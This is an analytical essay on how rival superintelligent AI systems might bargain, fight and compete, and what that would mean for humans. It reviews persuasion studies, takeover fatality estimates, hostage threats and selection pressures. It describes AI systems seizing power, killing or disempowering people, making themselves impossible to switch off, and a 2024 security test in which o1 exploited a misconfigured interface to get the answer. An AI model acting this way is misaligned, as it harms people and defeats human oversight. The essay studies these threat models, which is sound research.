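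Current models also persuade better than campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Chatting with a model raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the video lasted a minute at most and a typical chat had seven turns. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models can also beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

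People's choice of candidate is harder to change. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking for about six minutes with a model that supported her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). One of the researchers told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". Participants also knew the model would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

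An AI system recruiting allies needs people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the gains came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition takes very little effort, and the researchers had paid people to take part in the conversations. Still, an AI system might gain more allies by organising people who already share its declared aims than by converting opponents.

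In all these studies, each participant heard a single AI advocate on an issue. Rival systems would lobby the same people for opposite sides, and much of the effect might cancel out. In the immigration experiment, the gap between the most and least persuasive models was under four points. A small net advantage could decide a close election, but it wouldn't give a system control of a government. The scenario's route to influence, in which officials rely for months on an adviser that is usually right, is largely untested.

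### People as hostages

If an AI system cares about people, a rival can gain by threatening them. Suppose the theorem-prover counts the destruction of the town as a loss equal to 0.2 of the dam's output, in addition to the 0.1 it would lose in any war. If the probe-builder can ensure that any war destroys the town, the value of war to the theorem-prover falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The theorem-prover will now accept any share above 0.4, so the probe-builder can demand nearly 0.6. The theorem-prover's concern for the town has weakened its bargaining position and given the probe-builder a reason to keep the town within reach of its weapons. Threatening the town would achieve nothing if neither system cared about it.

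In the AI Futures Project's sequel, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, yet they get three-quarters of outer space. The other quarter goes to Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to people. In the bargaining model, a side with a 0.9 chance of winning would settle for 0.25 only if it counted war as a loss of at least 0.65 of everything at stake. Part of the gap arises because Elara-3 also gets the Earth and prefers a certain small share to a gamble. But its opponents also ask for more than their strength would justify because they know it wants to avoid human deaths.

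One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal. The theorem-prover's designers could make it care about something worthless, such as a particular metal sphere, and respond to threats against the sphere exactly as it would to threats against the town. If the sphere is slightly easier to threaten, the probe-builder should prefer to threaten it. The theorem-prover may still have to make concessions, but if negotiations fail and the probe-builder carries out its threat, it destroys the sphere instead of killing people.

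A surrogate goal is difficult to get right because the theorem-prover must give in just as readily over the sphere as over the town. If it gives in less readily, the probe-builder will go back to threatening the town, and if it gives in more readily, it invites threats that nobody would otherwise have made. The probe-builder also has to believe that the theorem-prover really cares about the sphere, which will be hard if the theorem-prover adopts that concern in the middle of a dispute. And a surrogate goal works only against threats made for leverage, so it won't protect the town if the probe-builder would flood it anyway in the course of seizing the dam.

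A policy of never giving in to threats would also discourage hostage-taking, but it is hard to keep for a system that cares about people, because a rival that doubts the policy may carry out a threat to test it. It might be safer to put people out of reach before a dispute begins, for example by moving the town's water supply and power lines away from anything the probe-builder controls. This weakens the threat whatever either system believes, but it is expensive, and there may be nowhere on Earth that a superintelligence couldn't reach.

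### Can the weaker side hold the balance?

The main objection to the colonial argument is that a weak party can have great influence when two strong ones are closely matched. If one AI system has 48 per cent of the power in the valley, its rival 42 and the town 10, whichever system the town joins will have a majority. The town can decide the contest if its strength exceeds the gap between the rivals. With a split of 60, 30 and 10, its support doesn't matter.

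The Iroquois Confederacy offers a somewhat encouraging precedent. In 1701 it made peace with both the French and the British, and for about half a century it stayed officially neutral while receiving gifts and trade from both. People could have something even more valuable to offer AI systems, because governments can transfer computing power by law. In *AI 2027*, American officials consider taking other companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. In the sequel, the president does something similar for Elara-3, and it overtakes its stronger rivals.

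To hold the balance, people must be able to change sides. A government that can't run its tax system or air defences without its AI adviser has lost that ability, even if its constitution still lets it switch. People also have to avoid undercutting one another. If any of five landowners could provide the site the probe-builder needs for a power station, each has a reason to accept less than the others. The Iroquois acted through a confederacy, while the governments in the sequel each answered Agent-4's offer separately.

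The analogy with colonial history is too pessimistic in one respect. Native nations had no say in how Europeans grew up or what they valued, whereas people build AI systems, choose how to train them and can test thousands of copies before giving any of them power. People can also decline to build more, though competition makes this difficult. If even one powerful system cared about people for their own sake, they might have an ally with a reason to stay loyal after the contest was over.

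In other respects the analogy may be too hopeful. Europeans in the Americas relied on local guides, traders and soldiers for generations, whereas robots might replace human labour within a few years. Peace between colonial powers was also rarely final. After Britain and France made peace in 1763, Native nations regained some of their bargaining power whenever Britain, Spain and the United States quarrelled over the continent. If two AI systems merged, they would no longer need human allies against each other.

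## Humans as bystanders: harm from fighting and from the use of resources

If the theorem-prover and the probe-builder fought over the dam, the townspeople in the valley could die as bystanders, though neither system would be trying to hurt them. They could also die if the two systems did not fight and kept building.

### When AI systems fight

Suppose the probe-builder wants to shut down the theorem-prover's computers. The easiest way may be to bring down the transmission lines that power them, but those lines also power the town's hospital and water pumps. The probe-builder gains nothing from a blackout in the town and has no reason to avoid one. If it breached the dam instead, the flood would reach the town within an hour.

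Human wars have harmed bystanders in much the same way. In 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power stations, which shut down water-treatment and sewage plants. Disease probably killed many more civilians over the following months than the bombs had. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world, paralysed ports run by the shipping company Maersk and, by a White House estimate, did about $10 billion of damage. AI systems use the same grids, cables and factories as everyone else, so attacks on them would be just as hard to contain, at least until they had built their own.

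Some weapons, such as germs, would kill people directly. A germ could cripple an AI system that still relies on human staff to run its power stations, while barely affecting a rival that has robots. Working for one AI system could therefore make people a target for another. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the more rogue AI systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example in a pandemic. If each of ten independent systems had a 5 per cent chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be about 40 per cent.

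In the online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader worried more about nuclear weapons. An AI system with just enough robots and factories to rebuild might start a nuclear war by forging human orders. The plan would be risky, but more attractive to a system that expected a rival to strike first. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. That may be too low, since some climate models predict billions of deaths from famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. An AI system that wanted people to survive could perhaps help feed them.

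### Long wars and quick surrenders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty", mainly of long wars that neither side can win. Their model gives a reason to expect such wars, because several AI systems survive only if their defences hold, and strong defences can also keep a war going for years.

Kokotajlo has guessed that AI conflicts might be much gentler than human wars. Hunter-gatherers often killed the men of a defeated group and enslaved the women, farming societies sometimes settled for tribute, and industrial nations have laws against massacring enemy civilians. If this trend continued, a war between AI systems might consist mostly of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking. A system that saw it was beaten would surrender at once and keep a smaller share of influence, and perhaps nobody would destroy any property. Kokotajlo was much less confident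 in this guess than in the prediction that AI systems would cut people out of their agreements.

The trend only weakly supports the guess, because the industrial nations that wrote those laws also fought two world wars, in which tens of millions of civilians died. A quick surrender also requires both sides to foresee who would win, and wars often start because the sides can't. Such a surrender seems most likely between systems that can inspect each other well. Even then, it would settle only what the losing system keeps, and the winner could do as it liked with the town.

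People could also suffer before any fighting began. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He argues that growing a few days faster would hardly change the total resources AI systems could eventually have, but it could give one system a much larger share. Each system therefore has a reason to seize land and power from people or to build without regard for pollution. Soares doubts that such struggles would last long, because a single AI system would probably gain a decisive advantage early. The two disagree about how quickly a lead can grow.

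Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one. In their example, a single system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. Suppose people survive under a single system only if it is aligned, never survive a persistent war between several, and have a chance s of surviving if several systems live in peace. If c is the chance of persistent war, several systems are safer as long as

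(1 − c) × s > 0.1.

If s is 0.5, this holds until the chance of war reaches 80 per cent, but if s is 0.12, it holds only up to 17 per cent. The case for having several systems therefore depends heavily on what the systems would do in peacetime with the places where people live.

### How little of the Sun's light reaches Earth

A common argument for optimism is that the solar system is enormous, so superintelligences would have no need of the Earth. The Earth's share of the Sun's output is easy to work out. A planet of radius R blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of πR². By the time the light has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The share is therefore

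πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Human bodies need far less than that. Eight billion of them use 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take about one part in 2,000, at the earlier estimate of 10,000 watts of sunlight per person.

If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze unless they left a gap for sunlight to reach it. The gap would lose them 4.5 ten-billionths of their energy. Yudkowsky points out that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and that Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who could use it. Being able to afford the gift doesn't mean he will make it. Even if he handed out $77 at random, his money would run out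 after about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could spend $77 on. Likewise, an AI system with no interest in people would lose a little energy by leaving the gap and gain nothing.

Some readers objected to the analogy because Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the analogy. They also objected that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which seems more modest than asking for a gift. But Arnault gave to causes that mattered to him, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and asking to keep something works only on someone who respects what others already have. Yudkowsky's argument does refute its intended target, the claim that the size of the solar system would itself protect people from AI systems that care nothing for them.

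It also assumes that some AI system would want nearly all of the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that companies would not stop at an easygoing system, because a more persistent one would earn them more. A lazy system might also build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. Yudkowsky's example of persistence is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. In a security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control interface, started the program itself and made it print the answer.

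Persisting at a single task is very different from seeking all of a star's energy output. But if there were many AI systems, only a few would need such ambitions. Greenblatt notes that a rapid industrial expansion would go ahead if some AI systems sought one, unless the others fought them or reached an agreement with them.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

Christiano argues, in reply to Soares, that if an AI system would lose so little by sparing people, a very small amount of concern for them might be enough for it to do so. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase the system's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The main disadvantage of sparing people would be a delay of perhaps about a month, while the system took care to keep the Earth habitable as its industry grew. The delay would put some resources permanently out of reach,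 because the universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies away. But this happens over billions of years, so a month makes very little difference.

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people nearer to 50 per cent than to 99, on the grounds that AI systems will probably have messy preferences, as humans do, and that there are many ways for one to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. People collectively spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, which is about $100, on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

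Soares expects even this much concern to be very hard to produce. An AI system might seem to care about people while it was weak, then stop caring once it had thought its goals through and could act on them fully. Soares argues that making a tiny amount of concern last through that change is almost as hard as aligning the system completely.

A system might also care about something that only resembles humanity. People who set out to protect nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and an AI system might similarly improve people until nobody recognisable was left. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which an AI system kills humanity but keeps scans of human brains in storage. It also breeds human-like creatures, which are to people roughly what corgis are to wolves, to sit in offices all day and approve of everything it does. An AI system with distorted concern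 for people could therefore be no better for them than an indifferent one, and possibly worse.

The Earth's survival also depends heavily on how an AI system weighs a small concern against a large one. If the system divides its resources in proportion to the weights of its goals, like the merged system in the earlier example, a weight of one billionth on preserving the Earth would be about enough to save it. But if every extra unit of energy is worth the same to the system, the Earth survives only if the system values it more than what it could do with an extra galaxy or so.

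One of Greenblatt's readers used fruit to illustrate the problem. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1 per cent of the time. Greenblatt replied that people often care in another way, which makes them accept small costs whatever else the money could buy. He added that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share this human habit.

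Neither side can settle this by looking at current models. These models learn from human writing, and companies train them to be considerate, so their successors seem more likely to have some concern for people than a mind with no such history. But nobody has observed what happens to a system's concern for people when the system undergoes the kind of change Soares has in mind.

### Keeping people for trade or as insurance

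An AI system that did not care about people might still keep them to sell to someone else. Soares accepts that it might record people's brains and one day sell the recordings to aliens, though most people would regard that as death. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth of an AI system's resources, compared with under a billionth for preserving the Earth. The system might therefore supply only the copies. A buyer might even prefer people frozen as they are today to people who go on living as they choose.

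Reputation might be another reason for a superintelligence to spare humans. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether Arnault would kill his own mother for $77 if other billionaires were going to hear about it. A superintelligence that wiped out its makers might look untrustworthy to other superintelligences, and sparing them would take few resources. Another reader replied that a superintelligence would see people as a type of rock, incapable of negotiating. The reply seems partly right to me, because how a system treats those who can't retaliate is poor evidence of how it would treat those who can. Few people refuse to deal with a company because of how it treats insects. People also couldn't enforce a bargain themselves. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that they would have no way to punish a superintelligence that broke its word.

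*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a kind of insurance. If people somewhere build an aligned superintelligence and eventually control many planets, they could run simulations of worlds on the verge of superintelligence, realistic enough to fool a young AI system. They would give ten real planets to any system that took over its simulated world but left the people there alone.

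An AI system that had just taken over the Earth could not be sure whether its world was real. By sparing people, it would lose one planet if the world was real and gain ten if it was one of these simulations. If p is the probability that it is in such a simulation, sparing people pays when

10p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. A system that wanted only to survive might need even less persuading, because a spare planet would be worth little to it.

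Soares objects that humanity may be so likely to fail that the civilisations that succeed are too rare to offer much. If success were as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, they could not give up even one star for those that failed. Matolcsi finds such long odds implausible. Soares also suggests that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that a few committed people could provide the resources for the scheme, and promises to contribute.

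Rivalry creates a further difficulty for Matolcsi's scheme. The AI system must bind itself never to harm people before it becomes much more intelligent, because a more intelligent system might be able to tell whether its world was real. But a closely matched rival threatens it most during that same period. A system that expects an attack next week may decide that it has no time to consider whether somebody is testing it, as a lone system could.

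### How many people might die

Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on all this. If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, Greenblatt estimates that about half of the people then alive would die on average and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent. In the cases without extinction, about 35 per cent of people would die on average, so the total comes to

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

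Industrial expansion contributes most to the risk of extinction. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from concern or from the prospect of trade, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. This leaves a 68 per cent chance that the systems have such a motive and it is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for systems that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

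Greenblatt estimates that if expansion did not cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. AI systems might also want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounted to death. Greenblatt thinks these motives add an 8 per cent chance of very many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

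These figures are guesses and have changed considerably. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. After publishing the notes, Greenblatt raised the estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35 per cent.

The average of one half may also be misleading. If factories began to make the planet uninhabitable, people would fight back while they still could. They might then stop the AI systems, or the AI systems might kill nearly everyone to remove the threat. It seems less likely that half of humanity would die and the rest would be left alone.

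An attempt at extermination could also fail. In *AI 2027*, biological weapons kill almost everyone within hours. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives superhuman technology to only one side, and that the attack would be far from certain to succeed if the defenders had it too. This is encouraging while people still direct powerful AI systems of their own, but it doesn't help people who have handed over their defences.

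### Scarcity before the AI systems leave Earth

The fractions in the arguments about sunlight and kindness are tiny because they are shares of the Sun's output or of the resources of distant galaxies. AI systems won't have either at first. While confined to the Earth, they will compete for land, electricity and cooling water that people already use. Farms and pasture take up more than a third of the world's land. Leaving all of it to people would be a serious sacrifice for AI systems with nowhere else to build, unlike leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere.

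The order of events in *AI 2027* shows why this matters. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI system then builds around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, before killing them because they are in the way. Its robots spread through the solar system only after that. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of material into orbit around the Sun, and the land that people lived on would have been a negligible part of what the AI system owned.

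Heat could kill people even if the AI systems left the farms alone. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If a robot economy powered by nuclear reactors started at that level and doubled every year, after ten years it would give off about 20,000 terawatts of heat, roughly a sixth as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by something like ten degrees Celsius, even without the extra warming from melting ice and moister air. Christiano considers this sort of damage from rapid industrialisation a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

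AI systems could avoid most of the harm by moving heavy industry into space early, or by building shelters for people before the damage became severe. Greenblatt guesses that building shelters would delay the AI systems by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. He guesses that leaving the Earth intact and growing in space instead would delay them by less than three years, and probably by less than one. These delays would be trivial for a single, patient AI system, but one that cared much more about what it could do now than later might refuse to wait even a month.

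In a race, a system that paused for a month could fall well behind its rivals. If each system's economy doubled every year, the one that paused would end up about 6 per cent smaller than a rival that didn't. If their economies doubled every month, it would be half the size. Greenblatt lists an industrial race among AI systems that can't coordinate among the cases where slight concern for people would not save them. If the theorem-prover and the probe-builder both agreed to wait a month, each would keep its position relative to the other and lose almost nothing.

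## Whether competition would punish AI systems that spare humans

If the theorem-prover and the probe-builder can't agree to wait, whichever one protects the town will fall behind, because its rival will build more factories while it builds shelters and cleans the river. Competition might leave AI systems with no slack, meaning resources they can use for things that don't help them compete. Systems that wanted to spare people would then have to stop doing so or become insignificant compared with systems that never tried.

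### How selection could work on AI systems

Natural selection can happen without genes or living things. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three, because companies and armies will adapt their systems to different jobs, developers will base new systems on old ones or imitate competitors' designs, and customers will copy whatever works best.

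Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Even if it seldom does, its owner will tend to earn more over time, and other companies will copy the instruction. Similarly, an agent that its owner can easily switch off is less likely to last than one the business can't run without. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this.

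Competition would remove concern for people from AI systems if that concern slowed their growth and brought nothing in return. Among lions, for example, a male that kills cubs fathered by other males can mate sooner with their mother, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Concern for people could disappear quickly too, because AI systems could go through many generations in the time it takes a person to grow up.

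The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's theory beyond biology, describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W.

Here z is the trait, for example the share of a system's growth that it spends on people. The system multiplies by a factor w, and W is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if systems that spend more on people multiply more slowly. The second term is an average, E, of the changes that happen when systems copy or redesign themselves, and it is zero if every copy is exact.

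Suppose half of all AI capacity belongs to systems that spend 1 per cent of their growth on people, and the rest to systems that spend nothing on them. In a year when the second group doubles, the first grows by a factor of about 1.986. Average spending on people falls from 0.5 per cent of growth to 0.498 per cent. Selection favours the systems that spend nothing, as Hendrycks fears, but at this rate it would take a very long time to matter.

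### How much growth people would cost

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Two AI systems start at the same size. One puts everything into growth and doubles every year, so after t years it has grown by a factor of 2ᵗ. The other gives a constant share c of its growth to people and grows by a factor of 2⁽¹⁻ᶜ⁾ᵗ. Its size compared with its rival's is therefore

2⁻ᶜᵗ.

| Share of growth spent on people | Relative size after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
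|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | one eighth | about a billionth | practically nothing |
| 1% | 93% | one half | about a thousandth |
| 4.5 parts in ten billion | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The last row shows the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. A system that gave up that fraction of its growth would lose about one three-millionth of its relative size in a thousand years.

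No system could double in size a thousand times, because that would make it about 10³⁰¹ times larger, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growing from humanity's present power use to the Sun's entire output takes about 44 doublings. By then, the system that spends 1 per cent would be 74 per cent of its rival's size, so it would be at a disadvantage but still a major power.

The table's figures also depend on people's share staying the same as the economy grows. If people instead need a fixed amount of land and energy, the system that sets it aside starts out behind but then grows as fast as its rival. Suppose each system starts with 100 units of resources, and one permanently sets aside 30 for people and invests the other 70. After ten doublings it has about 71,700 units and its rival has 102,400. It stays at about 70 per cent of its rival's size however long the two keep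 growing, whereas setting aside a percentage would reduce its growth every year.

That single loss would come at a dangerous time, though, while both systems were still confined to the Earth. If each system's chance of winning a war were proportional to its size, the chance of the system that spared humans would fall from 50 per cent to about 41. Its share in any settlement would probably fall by a similar amount. But thirty units is a high estimate, roughly what a system might give up by leaving all of today's farms and pastures alone. Growing people's food more compactly would take only a tiny fraction of the Earth's sunlight, and a system that gave up only that much would be almost as large as its rival.

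Whether competition puts AI systems that spare humans at a disadvantage therefore depends on what share of their resources this takes, and when. The share needed to keep people alive becomes trivial once AI systems have moved into space. A promise to give people 1 per cent of everything for ever would remain a significant burden, and a promise to leave the Earth as it is would require the largest sacrifice at the start.

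### Companies that end up supplying one another

People could also lose out through ordinary trade. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that starts with software for running companies. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing, increasingly trade with one another, until together they can make everything they need. They retire their human workers on generous terms.

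At first people do very well, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. This makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are better off. The companies make deals too quickly for human banks, so they switch to digital currencies that regulators can't easily track. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep producing for one another, and eventually farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

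Critch tells the story several times, with different details but nearly the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front and even if one of them wanders off for a while. If competition drives the process, correcting one company's AI system won't stop it, because a less careful competitor will take that company's place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure to compete as well as give each system better goals.

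The least convincing part of the story is that companies would stop paying their shareholders, since being able to pay them more is a reason to produce as much as possible. An aligned AI chief executive could invest as aggressively as any other and still spend the proceeds on the people it worked for. It would also warn them if the drinking water was running out. For the story to work, some of the systems must therefore be misaligned, or become so along the way.

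Competition could lead companies to stop correcting their AI systems, which would then gradually drift away from what their owners want. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week to correct its mistakes. The meetings slow the company down, so when a competitor drops its own meetings, the board does the same. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would fall behind.

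A few powerful governments could stop this if they understood the danger. They already regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and honest AI advisers would tell them that they would die if they did not act. The story is therefore much less likely if each AI system is reliably loyal to its own user. This argument does not apply in the valley, where neither system works for anyone. In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories and avoid war by dividing the planet among themselves, and people have no part in the agreement.

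### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments could follow the same path as companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people for two reasons: people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't function without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate its citizens and avoid provoking them too far. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and consumers can spend mainly because employers need their work.

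If AI systems did the work, paid the taxes and staffed the army, the second reason would disappear and the first would become weaker. A strike achieves nothing if machines can replace the strikers, and automated weapons might fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

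Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing. In the absolute kind, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Either could happen without a rebellion, with each AI system doing what its user asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people need. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people with AI to lose out to those who don't, so competition would select among companies and states as well as among AI systems.

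People can end up worse off when they rely on one institution to protect them from another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who have lost their jobs, the citizens can still buy food, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

The oil states make relative disempowerment seem more likely than starvation. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. However, every country so far has needed at least some of its people. Pensioners vote and have children who work, and even an absolute monarch needs human guards.

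*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is doubtful, because mass unemployment could cause bank failures, strikes or a change of government, and any of these could halt the construction of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and they think AI surveillance could allow states to stop protests before they begin. Much therefore depends on whether a crisis comes while people can still stop the machines. A slow decline might give people decades to notice the danger, but they might be comfortable for most of that time.

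### Breeding AI systems or letting them run wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are too broad to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dogs meet all three, because they vary, they resemble their parents and some have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, often by killing the ones that attacked people. Selfishness typically results from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, but when someone chooses, the result depends on what they want.

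By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated. People decided what to build, test and release; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes within separate family lines. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral".

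In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself. They are more worried that the first could turn into the second. Their main objection is that selecting cows for milk or sheep for wool doesn't make the animals harder to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people control animals only because people are more intelligent. Boudry quotes this objection and replies to it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

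Boudry answers that decades of work have made chess computers stronger but no harder to control. The comparison is weak for a reason given in Boudry's own paper with Friederich. A chess program has no knowledge of what it is or how it affects the world, while developers have strong incentives to build AI systems that have this knowledge.

Müller and his co-authors also point out that nobody controls the breeding overall. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, and some users will select for models that evade filters or hold people's attention. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers and dog owners bred today's crops and dogs too. Because they wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog instead of one selfish kind. This is a good answer as long as the breeders' preferences differ. If every company and army mainly wants to beat its competitors, their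 choices could all favor the same traits.

In Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites and deception evolved without anyone selecting for them. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model repeatedly rewrites AI agents. The agents reproduce mainly according to their scores on programming tests that people chose, so Boudry counts this as breeding rather than blind selection.

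Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice. Stamping them out would be difficult because each attempt would leave behind the systems best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. His expectation is reasonable if most of the powerful systems are still obedient.

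In the valley nobody breeds the theorem-prover or the probe-builder any more. By Boudry and Friederich's definition both are feral, since they control their own reproduction. But they would choose their successors with great care, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why this should involve less foresight than human breeding. That foresight would help the town only if the theorem-prover already cared about it, because then it would try to build successors that cared too.

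### How a kind system could survive

Computers can copy files almost perfectly, whereas animals can't prevent mutations in their young. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position. If a system makes three independent copies and uses whichever version at least two of them share, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion. The theorem-prover could protect its concern for people in this way for a very long time. It would still have to avoid changing its own goals, since a perfect copy preserves whatever goals the system has at the time.

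Exact copying removes the second term of the Price equation but not the first. In the growth example neither system ever changes its goals, and the one that spends 1 per cent still falls behind. Selfish systems can therefore outgrow kind ones even when reliable copying keeps the kind ones from turning selfish.

The theorem-prover may survive being outgrown. If a finished defence holds against any attacker, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, it could fall to half its rival's size and still protect the valley. It could then devote all the resources its defence doesn't need to the town. But if larger systems can always conquer smaller ones, it can give the town only what it can spare without falling too far behind. The balance between attack and defence therefore affects how kind a system can be, as well as how many systems survive.

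The rivals could also stop competing. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the struggles on which selection depends. If both systems spent 1 per cent on people, neither would gain on the other. The probe-builder has no interest in people, so it would want something in return for spending its 1 per cent. It might agree more readily to a permanent division of future resources that didn't depend on who grew faster. The theorem-prover could then spend its share as it liked, including on the town, without the probe-builder's help. Each system would have to be able to trust the other's promise to keep to the division, whether through readable code, a merger or some other means.

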